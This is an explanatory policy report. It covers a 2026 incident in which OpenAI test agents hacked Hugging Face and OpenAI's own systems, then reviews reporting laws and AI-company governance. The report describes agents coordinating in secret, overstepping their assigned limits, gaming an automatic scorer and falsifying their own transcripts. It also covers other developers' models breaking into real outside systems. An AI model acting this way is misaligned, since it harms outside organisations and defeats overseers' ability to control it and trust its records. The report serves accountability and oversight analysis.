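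OpenAI described these lapses differently in two documents it published on the same day. In a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have". Only the first wording admits a mistake. The difference may be an accident of editing, but a company facing lawsuits and questions from Congress has an obvious reason to prefer the second.

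### What the two August reports reveal

OpenAI's report is the only full account of how the company responded. Its 37 pages cover the months before the breach, the investigation and the planned repairs. It also reveals that agents used a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and an account at another company that OpenAI does not name. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model, from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

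OpenAI partly blames the design of the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also run the test without most of the safeguards in its public products. In a later experiment, it found that ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. This is useful evidence that the safeguards matter, but it comes from OpenAI itself.

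METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

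The two reports describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of discovering one another, the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide how they had got those answers. OpenAI's blog post also mentions the scorer, so the accounts don't contradict each other, but METR and Redwood's is more worrying because agents that plan to hide their cheating are also working against the people who check their conduct.

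The investigators also found that some agents had altered the records of what they had done, making small changes in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. If OpenAI publishes its logs, they may be unreliable because these agents were trying to falsify them.

METR and Redwood did not examine the earlier signs during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated the incident and planned its repairs. So no outsider has publicly examined why the test continued after 27 June, the part of the incident that reflects worst on people at the company.

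OpenAI also had a good deal of influence over the outside report. It set the period the investigators could study and could remove non-public information. It let them publish only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR wrote that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

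These conditions make the work an outside review rather than an audit, but they are not a good reason to dismiss it. The investigators stood by their conclusions, said that OpenAI had removed nothing important without a note in the text, and published findings that embarrassed the company. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. A larger practical weakness is that three people had six days on site to study an enormous amount of text, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

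### How much more should OpenAI have published?

Critics began asking for more information within days of OpenAI's first announcement. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, wanted "far more details" of the incident and more openness about how AI companies use their models internally (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a list of 13 areas to explore and soon afterwards became one of the three investigators.

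OpenAI's next update did little to satisfy them. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). Delangue called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

In a letter of 31 July, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a congressional cybersecurity subcommittee also asked for a briefing, concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice the attack as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On 10 August, 29 House members sent Sam Altman 23 questions and asked him to release the logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Their questions included how often OpenAI's agents had overstepped their limits in the past year, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to a government, an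 affected company or the public.

OpenAI told its critics in July that it was conducting a thorough review, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. It had good reasons to take time. Early accounts of a complicated attack are often wrong, and even METR and Redwood misidentified one of the leading agents until their third visit. A full transcript could teach criminals how to repeat the attack, expose other companies' passwords, or reveal unpatched software flaws. It could also show competitors how OpenAI trains its models.

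None of these reasons covers everything OpenAI left out. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the most notable omission as the instructions that researchers gave the agents. Those instructions would help readers judge whether the agents ignored a clear limit or never received one. OpenAI could also have explained why staff allowed the test to continue on 27 June, without naming them or describing a security flaw. Hugging Face, the victim, had published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems four weeks before OpenAI's report.

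A company has even less reason to keep an incident secret from a regulator, because it can share sensitive documents in confidence and officials can decide later what the public should see. The House members asked OpenAI how many similar events it had kept to itself, and a regulator would do well to ask every developer the same question each year.

OpenAI has promised clearer rules for when staff must raise concerns, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Better monitoring would not have solved the problem of 27 June, when staff had the alert and judged it acceptable to carry on, but the new rules on stopping a test might have.

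### Did California's law require a report?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. LawAI considered the California, New York and Illinois laws and found it "far from clear" whether they required a report.

Snow's position on the damage was well supported, since nobody is known to have been hurt and there is no sign of a billion-dollar loss. Whether the clause on deception applied is much less clear. Agents altered records of their own actions, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings about the altered records. However, the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and a court might decide that the incident did not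 show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That conclusion would be lenient, given that hundreds of agents had just attacked another company without human direction.

If the incident qualified and the reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell California. If New York's rule had been in force, the deadline there would have been 23 July. OpenAI announced the incident publicly before both dates, so neither law would have required earlier disclosure. A legal duty to report would have helped more if it had covered the events of late May and June, when agents had escaped their limits but had not yet broken into Hugging Face.

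OpenAI once fought California's SB 53 but has since asked the state to toughen it (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The company deserves some credit for asking, although a stricter law would also bind its competitors. A simple improvement would be to require developers to report any unauthorised entry by their own agents into an outside system, whatever the damage. Officials would then not have to guess how close an incident came to catastrophe.

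KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that on 4 September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading developers to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. A pact could take effect sooner than a new law, but companies could leave it.

### Government websites

In a further disclosure on 25 September, after the August reports, OpenAI said its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to the Associated Press story in Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). "Interacted" could mean anything from reading a public page to getting past a login, so what the agents did matters more than the number of sites.

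OpenAI also disclosed contact with Australian government sites and apologised in October. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to notify a foreign government whose systems its agents have entered. Who receives a report depends on where the law was passed, but an agent with internet access can cause trouble in any country. A duty to notify the owner of the affected system would address this better than another national reporting office, because the owner has to secure the system.

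### What Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

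Anthropic's mistake makes its models' behaviour easier to understand, because the models had been told that nothing around them was real, whereas OpenAI's agents had to defeat controls to reach the internet. Anthropic still judged its models' conduct misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, another difference from OpenAI's agents. But Anthropic was judging its own models, and its assessment did not cover a separate incident that British government testers reported.

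Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, CNN reported. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems, the first known breakout by a Google model.

Outside testers also found problems. According to the House members' letter, the UK AI Security Institute revealed on 4 August that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice used real outside accounts or services without permission during its tests. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, found another case in which models reached the internet after being told they had no access.

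All these disclosures came after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. The other developers' monitoring may have missed the break-ins until the announcement prompted them to search their old records, or they may have known already and kept quiet until a competitor's disclosure made it easier to speak. The dates on which each company's staff first noticed the problem would show which explanation is right, as they did for OpenAI. The number of incidents each company has disclosed is a poor measure of safety, because a developer that looks harder will find more.

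### The EU's planned investigations

The European Commission may soon ask for those dates. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Since August, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

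Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The argument is strongest for the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI never planned to sell. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product. If the exemption covers only the research model, a developer would have to tell the Commission about a break-in by a model that customers use, but not about the same break-in by a more capable model it keeps in-house.

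## Who can overrule the managers of an AI company?

Reporting laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Before a launch, the people best placed to stop an AI company's managers are its directors, its owners and any separate body the company has set up to oversee safety.

The ability to overrule an AI company's managers depends on four powers: appointing directors, dismissing the chief executive, stopping a release, and changing the company's rules. The power to change the rules probably matters most in the long run, because whoever holds it can take away the others. A separate power to stop a release is useful because directors who object to one feature of a chatbot are unlikely to dismiss the chief executive over it.

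| Company | Who appoints directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can stop a release that managers want | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The company's board, whose members the Foundation can replace | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or the company's board | The company, but the most important changes need the Foundation's approval |
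| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority, and the founders' special share decides the rest | The board | The board | The founders on most matters; the founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, who controls most of SpaceX's votes | In practice, only Musk | In practice, only Musk | Musk |
| Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | Alphabet's board, or its managers in the case of DeepMind's own head | Alphabet's managers or board | Page and Brin, if they agree |
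| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | In practice, only Zuckerberg | The board, as long as Zuckerberg accepts its decision | Zuckerberg |

### How OpenAI's restructuring divided power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024, it proposed letting the business run itself while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. OpenAI agreed under pressure from both officials to keep the nonprofit in control, and the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025.

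The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held a 26 per cent stake at the time, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, not the size of its stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors while it holds this stock, and it can also remove them.

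Other shareholders can remove directors too. They need a two-thirds vote and may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a coalition of critics who had campaigned against the original plan. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation uses its 26 per cent to protect a director, the share of the remaining votes that investors need is:

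0.667 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.90

Investors would struggle to gather nine-tenths of the other votes to remove a director they disliked. If they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so they could not easily take over the board.

The board of an ordinary PBC decides how much weight to give profit, as Claims Journal (2026) notes, but on safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. The rule also protects directors who delay a model, because investors who lost money could hardly complain that the directors had ignored profit.

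The stricter duty does not clearly cover other decisions, such as lobbying, and OpenAI has not published how it decides what counts as safety. For example, directors applying this rule to the flattering version of GPT-4o would have had to ignore the increase in daily use if the launch was a safety decision, but could have counted the increase in its favour if the launch was an ordinary product decision.

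The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, can require changes to a model or halt its release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. Neither that contract nor the 2024 document setting out the committee's powers is public.

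The committee's chair may not serve as a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive. If a warning never reaches the board, he will not get it this way either.

These arrangements are fairly hard to change. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, or to create most kinds of stock that can vote on directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. The attorney general has no veto under the agreement, but he can take a dispute to court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent. One weakness is that the Foundation's own directors decide whether to give up the special stock, and most of them are also directors of the company.

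### Two formal delays

In November 2025, the SSC had four members, including its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter said the committee could request delays until the company had dealt with a risk (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

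Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter answered under oath at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He said that nobody had pushed back.

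The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever managers bring it, but much weaker evidence that it steps in often enough. The quoted passages do not identify the models, the risks or the length of the delays, and since the committee dates from 2024, one or both delays may have come before the restructuring. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays it asked for caused them little trouble.

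OpenAI could settle some of this without revealing anything dangerous by publishing how long each delay lasted and what staff changed during it. A two-day wait for a missing document and a two-month wait for a new safeguard would both count as delays in Kolter's testimony, but they would suggest very different levels of influence by the committee.

### What the critics found in September 2026

In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's conduct with 20 commitments from the company's restructuring. It judged that OpenAI had met five and presumed that it was meeting eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It listed three as potential breaches. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The coalition found no definite breach, but it had serious doubts about the commitments that matter most for safety.

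The coalition's oldest complaint is that the two boards overlap. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says it wants the mission and commercial success to advance together and to "avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, since directors of a separate nonprofit would know less about the business. But the Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, and directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to dismiss themselves. That conflict remains even though they get yearly training on their separate duties.

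Some directors also have commercial interests in OpenAI's success. By the coalition's count, six of the ten have ties to the company or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince lead the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that the two joined the boards in July, while OpenAI was considering a 2027 stock market listing.

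A majority of OpenAI's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI meets the requirement if "independent" only means not working there. Customers' interests don't always match investors', because a bank that uses ChatGPT has good reason to want it to be safe. But the bank may also want the newest model quickly, so a director who runs it is not neutral about delaying a release.

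The coalition found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This was an odd description of a body with the power to halt releases, but he was answering a question about safety research and may not have meant to play down oversight.

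The company must lend the Foundation staff and resources free of charge, so the SSC may have help that outsiders can't see. Borrowed staff could explain a model's test results well enough, but they would be in a difficult position if the committee asked whether their own managers had ignored a warning. The Foundation, with a stake worth more than $100 billion, could easily afford a few analysts who answered only to the committee.

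The coalition also criticised the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI last changed the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and it does not mention the SSC's power to stop a release that its thresholds allow. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and may have done so without changing it.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI classed its Astra model as "critical" in cybersecurity without first updating the framework, although it had planned to do so before any model reached that level of danger. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it would add safeguards and update the framework, and that it had paused many Astra training and testing jobs until they met a stricter security standard. A pause costs money and slows a launch, so it is better evidence of caution than a revised document would be.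 But a company that writes the rules after building the model already knows which rules would delay its launch.

In May 2026, OpenAI had published another set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. The coalition considers it weaker. For example, it says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and it mostly covers models released to customers. California can fine OpenAI for breaking this framework, so the legally enforceable rules provide less coverage of models used inside the company, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

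Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the early warnings before that attack. The committee would share responsibility for letting the tests continue if managers told it, but it had no chance to use its powers in time if they did not. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked in September what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents.

### Paul Christiano and two deadlines

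On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He is a nonvoting observer on the board of OpenAI's company.

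OpenAI chose a board member who was unlikely to reassure investors. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices.

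Christiano also kept a job as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The Foundation said that in this role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals appear to cover only his government work, since his work on the committee concerns OpenAI. They deal with the clearest conflict of interest, but they also keep one of the government's best-qualified people from evaluating models.

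If the four earlier members stayed, three of the committee's five members still sit on the company's board. Christiano's expertise may matter more than his vote. A specialist can recognise when a reassuring test result proves little and ask for the missing data. Kolter says such questions have delayed models more often than formal requests have.

Under the restructuring, the Foundation needed a second director who did not sit on the company's board by late October 2026, and Christiano was appointed before that deadline. Delaware required two such directors, including the SSC's chair, and Christiano meets that condition. California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Read literally, this would have required someone already on the Foundation's board in 2025 to leave the company's board, which Christiano's appointment did not involve.

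The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement, but calls the appointment the "bare minimum" and says it came at the last minute. The criticism of the timing is unfair, since by the review's own count there were six weeks to spare. Its main complaint, that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, is stronger.

The company must also publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. It had not published one when the coalition wrote in September, and none had come to light by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The agreement sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year, though waiting that long would still be a poor start for a report meant to keep the public informed.

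OpenAI's mission has also caused alarm. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. The omission is unfortunate, but it does not change the directors' duties, which come from the company's charter and its agreements with the two states. These require OpenAI to keep its legal mission and to put it ahead of profit in safety decisions.

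In November, OpenAI started letting four outside groups assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They could give the SSC information that does not depend on managers, if they can report to it directly.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

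Anthropic has no body quite like the SSC. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company by choosing directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. It used to elect only one director, but its powers grew over time and as the company raised money. By October 2026 it controlled four of the seven board seats, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

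Bilanz also reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a more indirect power. The trust can elect and remove directors, but it has no vote on matters normally put to shareholders. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that the trust is entitled to advance notice of certain important actions. To stop a release, the trust would probably have to persuade the directors it elects or replace them.

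The trust can elect four of the seven directors, but its directors are a majority only if it fills all four seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted on 7 October that one of those seats was vacant. The trust had elected three of the remaining directors and shareholders had elected the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. While the seat stayed empty, the trust's directors could not win a vote without the support of Amodei or one of the other two shareholder-elected directors.

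The trustees' expertise matters too. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. They are experienced and hard to intimidate, but none made their name in AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Trustees can hire advisers, and a good judge of character may choose good directors without being able to interpret a system card. But trustees who wanted to challenge a particular release would rely heavily on other people's technical judgement.

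The October filing also gave Anthropic's seven founders a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. On these matters, ordinary shareholders cannot win a vote that the founders oppose.

The founders keep this control even if they sell or give away nearly all their ordinary shares. Lichtenberg's figures suggest that the seven together own about 10 per cent of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding. That would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company but still just over half the votes.

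Anthropic justifies this by calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters story. Founders who have given away most of their shares have less to gain personally from a risky launch, and impatient investors cannot outvote them if they delay it. But Amodei is a founder and the chief executive, so the arrangement protects managers from shareholders and gives no one new power over them.

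Founder control can end. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no end date.

### If the trust and the founders disagree

If Amodei wanted to release a new model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, the trustees could urge their four directors to block the launch. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who agreed, and the new majority could stop the release or dismiss Amodei. The founders' 50.1 per cent share would not directly prevent this, because it carries no vote on the trust's directors.

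The founders could respond by trying to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing this if the employees support them. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class of stock that lets them vote on a few matters but gives them no right to profits. Before these changes, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and supposed that any such power must be in the trust's agreement, which was not public.

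In a serious dispute, the trust could act first, but the founders could win later if employees supported them. Employees are a reasonable choice to settle it because they know more about the models than outside investors do. But many also own ordinary shares and would lose money if a delay hurt the company. The founders also hired these employees, who may never have met the four trustees.

Staff support also decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. Anthropic has gone further by giving employees a formal vote. This at least makes clear in advance who can settle a dispute, but trustees who expect to lose the vote may never start one.

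### Musk, Alphabet and Meta

The other three developers have no separate body that can stop a release on safety grounds. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. Because Musk controls SpaceX, nobody inside the company could have overruled him for long when Grok produced hateful posts and sexualised images. The only real check came from outsiders, including regulators, courts and app stores.

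Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet and has no shareholders of its own. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never named the members. DeepMind's founders later spent years asking for more legal independence without getting it. In 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and cancelled it about a week later, after staff objected to some of the members. DeepMind has internal safety councils, but their members are employees who answer to the managers whose plans they review.

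Those managers answer to Alphabet's board, and the board answers to Google's founders, Page and Brin, whose special shares have ten votes each. Neither founder runs the company day to day, so Alphabet's directors have more room to challenge the chief executive than Meta's do. But Alphabet's directors have no special duty to put safety before profit, and they must oversee a very large advertising business as well as AI.

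At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairman and controlling shareholder, with about 61 per cent of the votes in 2025. The directors could legally dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Meta's Oversight Board, made up of outside experts, can reverse the company's decisions about individual posts on its social networks, which shows that Meta will accept binding decisions from outsiders on a narrow question. But the board has no authority over whether Meta releases a model, and it did not approve the rules that let chatbots have romantic conversations with children.

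### Do these structures restrain managers?

OpenAI has the strongest formal safeguards of the five companies. It is the only one with a separate committee that can halt a release directly, and two attorneys general can go to court if it breaks its commitments. Kolter's two delays show that the committee has used its influence. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California is investigating the Hugging Face incident, so the state has not left OpenAI to supervise itself.

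The same review goes too far in arguing that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. OpenAI has delayed models, paused work on Astra and appointed a director who thinks the industry is running an unacceptable risk. A better criticism is that OpenAI took most of these steps when the sacrifice was modest or after a public embarrassment. The public has not seen the SSC block a launch that managers badly wanted and investors were waiting for.

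The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate. It owns a large stake in the company, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this could favour speed over caution. The directors wouldn't receive the money themselves, but that may make the temptation stronger, because a director can sincerely believe that an earlier launch will pay for worthy causes such as medical research.

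Investors have accepted founder control at many technology companies, so a company that wants to resist shareholder pressure often can. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The most promising companies can more easily insist on founder control because investors are keen to buy their shares anyway, so these figures don't show that founder control improves companies.

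The effects of founder control depend heavily on the founders. At Anthropic, it protects people who say they want to develop AI cautiously, while at xAI it protected a founder whose company had very few people working on Grok's safety. When a company's structure relies on its founders' good intentions, outsiders have little recourse if those intentions change. Anthropic's trust is a check that xAI lacks, but it has not yet had to oppose the founders in public.

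OpenAI's planned stock market listing may bring in investors who want more say over the company. OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to create most kinds of stock that carry a vote on directors. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so they would be deciding whether to approve their own board's plan.

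## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove Sam Altman, and was he candid?

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days after announcing the dismissal, they agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

OpenAI's board had six directors. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three were outsiders. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. The outsiders needed at least one insider to form a majority, and Sutskever joined them.

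| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 November | The four directors settled on dismissing Altman and asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to take over temporarily |
| 17 November | The board told Altman by video call and announced its decision; Brockman lost his board seat and resigned from the company |
| 18 November | Executives and investors pressed for Altman's return; directors discussed a merger with Anthropic |
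| 19 November | Talks with Altman failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch |
| 20 November | Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues; most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them |
| 21 November | The board agreed to reinstate Altman; D'Angelo stayed as a director, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him |

### Why the board lost

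The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no example. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication, not wrongdoing, finances or safety. Altman was popular with employees, and they could not name anything he had done wrong. Even Murati, his temporary replacement, pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

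The directors had reasons for saying so little. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that they felt unable to reveal that Murati herself had supplied much of their evidence. They had also prepared in secret. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever says he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

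The board's secrecy kept Altman from stopping the vote, but it also left the directors without a case to present to staff, investors or Microsoft. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The sale would have made many of them rich, but it looked unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

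Microsoft's offer of jobs then made it safe for OpenAI's employees to threaten to leave. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but the directors had given it almost no warning that they would fire Altman. On 20 November it said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and it soon promised to match the pay of anyone who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned.

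The board had not told employees what the complaints about Altman were, so the 700 signatures on the letter don't show that employees had weighed those complaints and rejected them. Once most of their colleagues had signed, employees with shares also had little reason to refuse, because OpenAI would have been worth very little with only 70 employees. Some signed out of loyalty and some for the money, and many probably just wanted the company to survive.

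Sutskever signed too. He testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In his deposition, he said he had not been worried about losing his shares.

Executives had told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would betray its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that a collapse could be consistent with the mission. That view has some basis, because directors of a nonprofit owe their duty to its purpose, not its survival. But the staff would have carried on with much the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have stopped them. By letting OpenAI collapse, the directors would have lost their influence over the technology without slowing it down much.

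Talks with Anthropic offered another way to resolve the crisis. Sutskever said the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. In exchange for his reinstatement, Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened, and he and Brockman returned without their board seats.

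### What Sutskever's memos contained

The case against Altman rested heavily on a document that Sutskever wrote in the autumn of 2023. He had already told the three outside directors about his concerns, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever replied with the document, which he sent as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

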